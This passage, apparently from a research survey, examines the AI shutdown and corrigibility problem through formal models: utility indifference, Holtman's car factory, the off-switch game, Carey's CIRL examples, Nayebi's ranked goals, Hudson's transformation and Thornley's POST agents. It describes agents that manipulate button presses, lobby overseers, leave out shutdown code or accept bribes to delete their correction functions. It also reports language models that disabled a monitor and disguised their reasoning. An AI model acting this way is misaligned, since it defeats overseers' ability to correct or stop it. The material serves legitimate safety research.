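It doesn't, because the agent can influence which situations are the ones without a press. Soares and colleagues give an example in which N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch the toss. If the programmers' decision has nothing to do with the coin, this is worth

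0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5.

Alternatively, the agent can build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of N given no press is

1 · 10 + 0 · 0 = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but then the arm presses the button and the correction term gives the agent as much utility as it would expect if the coin had landed heads. This violates the third desideratum. If somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it, which violates the second.

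This seems harmless with a coin. But an agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it suffers a setback, so that people shut it down only then. If it expected people to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

Theorem 4 still holds, but it covers only actions that do worse by N, given that the button is not pressed, and that change the chance of its being pressed. The arm does better by that measure, so it falls outside the theorem's description of manipulation. Soares and colleagues had warned that this description was neither necessary nor sufficient, and their own example confirms it. They compared the agent's behaviour with evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the news of it would be, and which David Lewis criticized as "an irrational policy of managing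 the news". They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help, but did not develop the idea.

### Paying for what the agent actually lost

The original correction uses a conditional expectation: how well does the agent do, on average, in the cases where nobody presses the button? The repair is to use a counterfactual one: given how things stood when somebody pressed the button, how well would the agent have done if nobody had? If the coin has landed tails, the answer is 0, so the arm brings no compensation. Building it is worth

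0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5,

the same as watching. If it costs anything to build, the agent won't build it. The agent also has no reason to remove an arm that presses the button on heads, since it would receive the full 10 after the press.

Armstrong's own versions were already close to this. In 2010 he compared possible worlds that share the same history up to some random event, such as a quantum measurement. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015), the button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event almost always lets it through but occasionally blocks it. After a press, the agent receives what it would have expected if the event had blocked the signal. An arm can't improve on this, because blocking a signal doesn't turn tails into heads. However, the agent plans as if the signal will never get through, so it would bet on the signal being blocked at absurd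 odds. Soares and colleagues mention such bad gambles as a weakness of Armstrong's approach.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate the compensation from what has actually happened by the time the agent's goal changes. Suppose an agent has reward function R until a set time and R′ afterwards. Just after the change, with history h, it receives

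C = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, h).

V\*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect to earn under R from that point on, and V(R′, h) is what it does expect to earn under R′. This agent provably acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it.

Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. If the robot adds up its rewards for the two jobs, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Its expected reward is then 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. The correction cancels whatever the robot would gain at the bar by handing out extra wristbands, so it goes by people's appearance at the door and still serves anyone with a wristband later.

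Someone in a 2025 forum discussion applied the same idea to a button that anyone might press at any time. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10 for the ten minutes he loses. If the cathedral were nearer than the bridge, he would pay back the difference. Bob therefore has no reason to take the button from Alice or influence whether she presses it. He also can't profit by getting her to press it during a traffic jam, because the payment takes account of the traffic at that moment.

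In the toy model, then, the problem of the agent's incentives towards the button has a solution, under which the agent neither gains nor loses from the press itself. The agent could still disable the button if that helped with its work, for example because it needed the parts.

### Successors that ignore the button

Bob's indifference also makes him a poor planner. Suppose a slightly longer route would take him close to both the bridge and the cathedral. Someone who thought Alice might press the button would consider the longer route, but Bob won't accept even a second's delay, because he knows he will be compensated if she presses it.

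Theorem 6 concerns the same behaviour in a setting where it matters more. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose it can save a little effort by leaving out the code that makes the machines stop when someone presses the button. Without the code, the project is worth 100 according to N, but S assigns −1,000 if a press comes and the machines keep going. With the code, the project is worth 99.99 according to N, and S assigns 0 after a press. The agent's total utility after a press is then

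without the code: −1,000 + [100 − (−1,000)] = 100

with the code: 0 + [99.99 − 0] = 99.99.

The agent leaves the code out. The damage under S makes no difference, because the correction grows by the same amount. In general, by Theorem 6, the agent prefers whichever action is better under N, however small the advantage and however bad the result under S. Replacing the conditional expectation with a counterfactual one doesn't help, because the correction still fully offsets the damage.

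Armstrong accepted that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value after the change for a tiny gain now, and he called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though perhaps an undesirable one. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* treats indifference as partial progress, because an indifferent agent apparently wouldn't repair a broken off switch. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference makes an agent follow shutdown instructions. Among them are that the agent can still obey later no matter what it did earlier and that caution has no downside, neither of which holds on the construction site.

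The difficulty comes from the desiderata. The fifth requires the agent to maximize N until somebody presses the button, and a true N-maximizer would leave out the code to gain 0.01. The fourth requires the agent to include it. If making successors obedient reduces N by any amount, no agent can fully satisfy both, whether or not it maximizes expected utility. The word "otherwise" in the fifth desideratum could allow an exception for successors, but then somebody has to decide how much N the agent should give up to make them obedient. Soares and colleagues noticed this tension and ruled out "whatever it takes", because such an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

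*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves a related result, that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to shutdown and "sane pure bets", a condition on its preferences between actions that leave the probability of shutdown the same. The construction site shows why one might want such a condition. Leaving out the code doesn't affect whether anyone will press the button, but it makes the result of a press much worse.

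### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first released in 2019) attributes part of the 2015 failure to how the model represents agents. In the 2015 model, the utility function is outside the world and nothing can alter it, so the agent never needs to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent, an accident or an attacker could change it. The agent evaluates any such change by its current reward function, so it usually has a reason to prevent the change.

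Holtman developed his proofs alongside a simulation of a car factory. The agent can make ten cars at each step. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that, while an electric car is always worth 1. The agent can also make nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, they press it at the end of the sixth step.

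Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay. At one level of lobbying power, Holtman stopped the lobbying by raising the reward for an electric car made after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still delayed the press, and at 2.5 it hastened it, roughly as one would expect from Theorems 1 and 2. Holtman's correction removes the need for this tuning. When people press the button, the agent receives the reward it could still have expected from its normal goal, minus what a shutdown agent could expect, and it calculates both from the actual state of the world. With this correction, the agent made petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, and it never lobbied, even when a single lobbying action could have moved the press by five steps.

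The correction also gives the agent a reason to protect its shutdown goal. The amount subtracted is what an agent with an intact shutdown goal could achieve. If the agent damages that goal, it will achieve less after the button is pressed, but the same amount will still be subtracted. Holtman proves that the agent therefore avoids such damage as long as there is some chance that the button will be pressed.

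Subagents are harder to handle. If the agent builds a second assembly line that nobody can stop, even an agent with an intact shutdown goal can achieve less after the button is pressed, so the amount subtracted falls too. The agent is therefore indifferent between a line it can stop and one it can't. Holtman fixes this by subtracting 10,000 from the normal reward if the world reaches a state in which a shutdown agent could not achieve some minimum. In the simulation, the agent then builds the line it can stop. This settles the conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata by giving obedience a numerical value in the normal reward, so the fifth now applies to a slightly altered normal goal.

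Holtman adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain whatever sensors and actuators it will need for shutdown to be at least minimally successful. He concludes that his agent satisfies all six under certain conditions, but he supports some of these claims more rigorously than others.

| Desideratum | How Holtman supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Formal proof |
| 2 and 3. Neither prevent nor cause a press | Argument, assuming that N contains no incentive of its own to tamper with the button and that tampering uses up resources |
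| 4. Obedient subagents and successors | Formal proof that the agent protects its own shutdown goal; simulation and argument for subagents |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Formal proof, with the penalty included in the normal goal |
| 6. Keep shutdown workable | Simulation and argument, assuming that the world isn't hostile to it |

The argument is weakest for subagents that work on only part of the task. If a subagent makes petrol engines but no finished cars, neither the shutdown reward nor the penalty gives the main agent a reason to make that subagent stoppable. Holtman still expects advanced agents to want subagents they can stop and redirect, because the agents' plans may change. That is plausible, but he doesn't prove it.

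He also simulated a version of the coin example in which the agent can bet one step's car production, double or nothing. To bet, it must build an arm that presses the button after a loss, and building the arm takes no resources. With a correction based on the 2015 formula, the agent bets even when its chance of winning is only 30%. With Holtman's correction, it bets only when the odds are good enough, but it still builds the arm to do so, which violates the third desideratum. Holtman's remedy is to let the agent bet without the arm and to make the arm take a lot of resources to build.

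The proofs also require that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact, which won't be true in every world. Holtman imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, and a Bribal Cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars for deleting its correction function. The agent accepts a bribe of six cars. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function makes it refuse 5,004 cars, but it still accepts 5,006.

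An early version of the proof assumed that the world reacts the same way whatever reward function the agent has. When Holtman tried to drop this assumption, he discovered what he calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent can build a device that would detect an agent with only the shutdown reward and disrupt that agent's production of electric cars. The device never activates, because the real agent has the combined reward function. But it lowers the calculated value of shutdown, which increases the agent's compensation. A revised correction function removes this incentive.

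Making Holtman's agent corrigible also gives it some of Bob's short-sightedness. It will spend the sixth step improving a petrol production line even though it knows that people are about to press the button and that it will never use the improvement.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) lets the agent refuse any change to its goal without effort, so it has no reason to work at blocking one. The reward for each action is how well that action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. An agent crossing a grid towards a target could detour to disable the shutdown signal, but the detour takes time, so it does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown if the signal comes. The method meets the first, second, third and fifth desiderata, provided that disrupting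 the signal reduces the agent's reward at least slightly. Meeting the fourth requires an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts several goals in a strict order of priority and proves the same four desiderata for a single step.

### What was never in the model

None of these agents understands that it may be flawed. In the 2015 model, N might be wrong, but the agent cannot represent that possibility. It shuts down after a press because S rewards shutdown, and it would do the same if a falling branch had hit the button. The press gives it no information about its goal. By Theorem 5, before the press it acts as if nobody will ever need to correct it, which is almost the opposite of the original idea.

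Taken literally, the third desideratum even seems to exclude something that an agent aware of its own flaws ought to do. If the agent discovers a dangerous mistake in its goal and tells the programmers, who then press the button, it has caused the press. Soares and colleagues had a good reason for this desideratum, since an agent that gained from being shut down might do harm to get shut down. But the desideratum doesn't distinguish between manipulating people into pressing the button and giving them a good reason to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it, on the grounds that agents perhaps should encourage shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe.

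Satisfying the list also does not guarantee the behaviour people had in mind. Holtman reports that in later work he found a case where an agent that provably satisfies all six desiderata may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". Soares and colleagues had presented the button only as a small model for studying corrigibility, and thought the eventual framework would probably look nothing like theirs.

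## Corrigibility as a game with a human, and as a ranking of goals

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a press of the shutdown button as evidence about the agent's goals, whereas the agents in the shutdown models learn nothing about their goals from it. The agent in the game tries to do what a particular person wants without knowing exactly what that is, and it accepts shutdown because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. Later researchers found that this works only under strong assumptions, and some of them went back to rewarding obedience directly.

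### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot is considering one action. Its only aim is to maximize a human's utility, but it doesn't know what the action is worth to her. She knows, but she can't write her utility function down. The robot can act without asking her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when it is good for her, so the robot's options are worth

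acting at once: 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−10) = 2

switching off: 0

waiting: 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6.

The robot waits because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, waiting for a rational human to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

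The argument works only if the press is related to the value of the action. If a random fault cut the power half the time, waiting would be worth only 1/2 · 2 = 1, and the robot would rather act at once. Unlike the agent in the 2015 model, this robot can therefore tell a human decision from an accident such as a falling branch.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

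0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 + 0.4 · e · (−10) = 6 − 10e,

and the robot stops deferring when e exceeds 0.4. This is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. In general, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 1/2, it waits only while e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 95% sure will overrule a human who errs one time in ten. That is sometimes the right thing to do: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

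They also analyse a more realistic kind of error, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, but designers can't add unlimited uncertainty, because a robot that is too uncertain can't tell which action to propose. The resulting loss grows with the number of possible actions.

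The game preserves the intuition that a corrigible agent knows it may be mistaken, and nobody has to reward the robot for shutting down. But it assumes that the robot already wants what is good for the human and has well-calibrated doubts about what that is. It also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the human is the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. In the example, a robot that could discover the action's value by itself would get 6, compared with 6 − 10e for asking, so even a very small chance of human error would give it a reason to bypass her.

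### When the programmers make a mistake

Soares and colleagues had already argued that an agent can be uncertain about how to satisfy people without doubting the instruction its programmers gave it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey gives formal examples of this problem. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns a person's goals from her behaviour. The off-switch game is based on this framework.

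In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. But in one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and treats the human's instructions as evidence about it, as it should according to the theory. But 2 + 52θ is greater than 1 for both values of θ, so no instruction can change its decision. When θ is 1, it takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, and the human's payoff is −50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The human can never gain more than 2, so her expected result is negative whatever she does.

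The theorems about deference don't apply here because they require the robot to have correct beliefs about the human's reward. Carey objects that people want a shutdown button precisely for cases in which the programmers have given the robot incorrect beliefs.

Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order helps. The human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else, which gives an expected value of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the order, it takes that route. Carey also considers a test proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys every instruction for a trial period and keeps deferring if it predicted those instructions badly. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a harmful one as the same action. It will predict the human's instructions perfectly,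 pass the test and then take the harmful action every time.

Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that people can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. The rest of the system should have no incentive to damage the module and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible within the CIRL framework, but he doesn't give a design.

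### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one example, an assistant has a program for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern code, and the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs for both of them:

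| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the program is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the two also gain the 3 in the top left corner, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4. No other policy does better, so the best assistant runs legacy code without asking even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

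Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer, at no cost, to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing it doesn't. One might expect that giving the human more information would always move the assistant towards deference, but they found counterexamples. In one of them there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

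| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B code, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. The payoff is higher because a request now tells the user that the code is type B, and a user who knows her exact version can refuse in the one case where running it would lose 5.

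Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can again always defer without loss.

In all these cases the assistant bypasses the human because that benefits her on average. In this framework deference is only a means to her utility, so the assistant stops deferring when deference no longer helps her. That would be fine if designers could be sure that the assistant's goal was right.

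### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey later worked with Tom Everitt on a definition that doesn't depend on how the agent is built. In *Human Control*, they call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions, where U is the human's utility and 0 is a neutral outcome:

- Obedience: P(off | do(request)) = 1. If something made the human request shutdown, the agent and all its subagents would certainly shut down.
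- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect a better result from shutdown than from letting the agent continue. The agent must ensure that this is so, for example by not deceiving her.
- Caution: E[U if off] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would not leave her worse off than neutral on average. Otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

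Together these conditions guarantee that the agent has non-negative expected utility for the human. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the agent shut down every time, and caution ensures that shutting down every time has non-negative expected utility.

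Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance keep the human in control if her values change. An agent that is obedient and ensures vigilance leaves her no worse off than shutdown would after any change in her values that doesn't make her less vigilant, and no other agent does. Their counterexample is a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she asks. It shuts down whenever it should, but it would fail her if her values changed so that she simply wanted it to obey.

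The definition covers disobedient subagents and deception about shutdown, both of which were part of the original intuition. It still permits some manipulation. An agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, because a vigilant human would let it continue. The definition also relies on the human's true utility function to define vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt admit that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. The definition is therefore more useful for judging designs than as a design itself.

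They use it to compare indifference with a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor called causal indifference. In the notation of the 2015 model, Taylor's agent maximizes

E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)].

Both terms fix in advance whether anyone presses the button, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the press. But it does prepare for one. On the construction site where an agent can save a little effort by leaving out the code that stops the machines, the two options are worth

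without the code: 100 + (−1,000) = −900

with the code: 99.99 + 0 = 99.99.

Taylor's agent includes the code, unlike the indifferent agent of 2015. To do this, it gives up 0.01 of its normal goal, N, before any button press, so it doesn't quite meet the requirement to maximize N until then. Carey and Everitt note that it still has no reason to keep people properly informed.

### Five goals in order of priority

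In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi begins with an impossibility result. He considers agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards in environments with three features: an action that shuts the agent down for a reward of 0, an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and catastrophic states that people hate but that have positive rewards. He concludes that no single reward function satisfies all five of the 2015 desiderata in every such environment. The result depends largely on its assumptions, since an agent that counts the replacement rewards at face value will obviously seek them. Holtman's agents judge a change to their reward function by their current function, so they usually resist the change.

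Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five goals and weights them so that a more important goal always outweighs the less important ones. The last column of the table below lists weights that meet his conditions if the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1.

| Goal | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for permission, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 44 |
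| Switch access | Penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | Penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals are | 21 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness | 1 |

An agent that acts without permission loses 2 · 44 = 88 points. It could gain at most 44 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 20 for the task, or 85 in total, so it waits. Lying loses 44 points and can gain at most 41, and an avoidable impact loses 21 and can gain at most 20. Nayebi's first theorem generalizes this calculation to show that in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, with messages added, every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, has minimal impact, and pursues its task only within those limits.

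Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent defers to the human no matter how little she knows or how badly she decides. Deferring can lower the payoff, as in the file-deletion game, where an agent that always asked and couldn't tell the user which code it had would get a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4. The theorem escapes the impossibility result because its agent, in a single round, has no action that replaces the number it maximizes with a much larger one. Nayebi attributes the escape to the theorem's weights, but a weighted sum of five goals is still a single number, and an agent able to replace it with a much larger one could have the same reason to do so.

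The construction looks a lot like what Soares and colleagues warned against, since it adds penalties to an agent that still has a different goal. The penalties are sufficient within the game because the agent has only three moves and a set of messages, and the scores cover all of them. But the agent can still choose among the true statements with the least impact, and in Nayebi's proof it picks the one with the best expected result for its task, given how the human will respond. If the task goal is wrong, the agent has a reason to choose the true statements most likely to win approval for a bad plan. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi answers that the impact penalty blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. That works only if the designers' list of other goals captures the harm. Because the agent isn't uncertain about its task goal, the designers have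 to anticipate its mistakes when they write the list.

Nayebi also gives a bound for agents that learn their goals imperfectly. The probability that the agent acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_plan + 4ε_model).

The Δs are the safety margins, which are 3, 3 and 1 in the example. ε_plan is how far the agent falls short of optimal planning, and ε_model is the largest error in its learned total score. If the agent plans perfectly and its score is never off by more than 0.015, the probability of failure is at most 5/3 · 0.06 = 10%. Raising the weights widens the margins but also magnifies errors in the learned goals. The abstract gives the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error in any situation. A system can have a very small average error and still be badly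 wrong in rare situations, which are probably where a shutdown button matters most.

The extension to several rounds requires every new agent to inherit the same five goals, which is how Nayebi satisfies the desideratum about successors. Unless the designers cap the rewards, the proof works only if delaying a reward by one round cuts its value to less than a third. The bound also weakens quickly as rounds are added. With a discount rate of 1/4, it is 341 times as large for five rounds as for one, and about 350,000 times as large for ten.

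An agent can be perfectly corrigible without being useful. In one of Nayebi's examples, an agent always asks permission for an action worth −2, when shutting down is worth −1, and the human always says yes, so the agent is corrigible but harmful. Another agent disables its off switch and then does something slightly beneficial, which makes it helpful but not corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions about the human and the environment, vigilance and caution, which come from Carey and Everitt.

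Nayebi's last main result concerns agents that an attacker has modified. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), because one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program stops. People can still prove particular agents safe, and Nayebi shows that a verifier can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

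### Acting as if it had refused

Hudson doesn't require the agent to want what people want, or to have a separate goal for each kind of good behaviour. His construction, in which the agent can refuse updates for free but gets a small bonus for accepting them, works with almost any goal. If Q(s, a, refuse) is the total reward that the agent could expect under its original goal after taking action a in state s and refusing any update, the new reward is

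R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ,

where δ is the bonus. The agent receives this reward, the only one it cares about, after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

In the grid example, suppose the agent gets 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for every step. The direct route takes four steps, with a 50% chance of a shutdown signal halfway, and the detour to disable the signal adds two. With δ = 0.1, the agent's options are worth

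| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2 | 6.1 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 4 | 4 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 4 | 4.1 |

If the designers kept the original goal and only forbade the agent to refuse shutdown, it would take the detour. With the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

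Hudson calls a goal corrigible when the agent's best actions would stay the same if updates sent through the approved channels never took effect. His main theorem is that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, provided that the original goal doesn't value its own preservation for its own sake. If the effects of actions on the world also don't depend on the agent's goal, the agent does just as well by its original goal until somebody sends an update, and no other corrigible goal does better. The agent also lets people interrupt an action halfway through, and it has no incentive to tamper with the goal, because tampering would come too late to affect the reward.

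This keeps the part of the intuition about not resisting correction, whether the agent's goal is good or badly mistaken. In Carey's example, a sign error wouldn't make the agent resist. But Hudson assumes that the agent loses nothing by refusing, that it can predict the results of refusing, and that blocking an update always leaves it worse off. The agent also plans as if no correction will ever take effect, so it doesn't prepare for one.

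Ensuring that successors are corrigible requires an additional penalty for actions that create agents without corrigible goals, and Hudson assumes that the designers know which actions those are. He suggests that, for now, they could list actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The assumption is awkward because he argues elsewhere in the paper that designers can't list every way of blocking an update and should instead remove the incentive to block it.

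Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent heading for a target had to accept shutdown signals from an approved channel but could disable signals from another. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained with ordinary rewards, extra rewards for updates or hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In the second, the agent picked fruit and could receive an update that made it stop picking unripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour, but agents given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

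Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models' goal was to pass the tests and they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment shows that the models could follow a description of the goal, but training might not instil the goal as reliably. The models still cheated on 92% of the tasks, as the theory predicts, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place until someone corrects it.

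## Corrigibility without complete preferences, and corrigibility as human power

Most of the designs so far give the agent a single number to maximize, so its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley thinks completeness is a large part of what makes the shutdown problem hard, and he wants to train agents without it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, still wants the agent to maximize a number, but with corrigibility as its only goal.

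### Why agents with complete preferences care about the button

In 2024 Thornley published a theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will press the button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower this probability to 10% or raise it to 90%. The agent lowers the probability if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and raises it if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists the theorem's six assumptions. Five are fairly ordinary: the agent's preferences are transitive, they don't depend on which other options are available, it prefers a higher chance of a better result, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between results it is indifferent between, and it plans by reasoning backwards. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows from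 tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

The agent therefore leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two results. Thornley (2025) explains in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* why this will be rare if the agent has complete preferences. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one. If the long run improves by even one paperclip, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown, while any improvement to the short run may lead the agent to seek shutdown. Designers would have to keep the two exactly balanced, much as Soares and colleagues would have had to with a fixed shutdown reward.

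In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request could change an agent's mind by giving it evidence that carrying on is dangerous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care about having ignored them, contrary to the sixth assumption. The objection seems right for agents with fairly decent goals, but Thornley wants a safeguard for agents whose training has failed to produce such goals. He also doubts that designers can reliably train an agent to dislike resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human judgements. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them.

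### No preference about length

A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until its shutdown, and its length is the time that takes. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Suppose an agent has to write a policy memo and can choose between four trajectories, with these scores out of 10:

| | Better memo | Worse memo |
|---|---|---|
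| Keep the usual shutdown time | 7 | 6 |
| Ask for more time | 10 | 8 |

An agent that satisfies POST prefers 7 to 6 and 10 to 8, but has no preference between either short trajectory and either long one. These are preferential gaps rather than indifference, and no improvement to a memo would create a preference between lengths. On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. This agent therefore picks a length at random and then writes the best memo it can in that time.

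An agent that decided at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world never directly chooses how long it runs before shutdown. Whatever it does, people might shut it down early or late, so its options differ only in how likely each length is. If a shop gives away ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't bribe the owner to make pistachio more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls this Neutrality. He proves it from the ice cream principle and an extension of POST to uncertain options, which requires three further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

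For example, suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips:

| | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 90% | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because resisting yields an expected 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 paperclips and allowing shutdown yields only 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at either length, so the agent allows it, however much resisting would improve its chances of running longer.

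The argument holds only if resisting shutdown makes the agent less able to pursue its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, since resisting takes time and energy that the agent could use for that goal. One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. Thornley proposes having several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

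### What neutral agents will and won't do

Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for an early shutdown and the other for a late one. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. With further assumptions that put the utilities for different lengths on one scale, Thornley proves that the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l).

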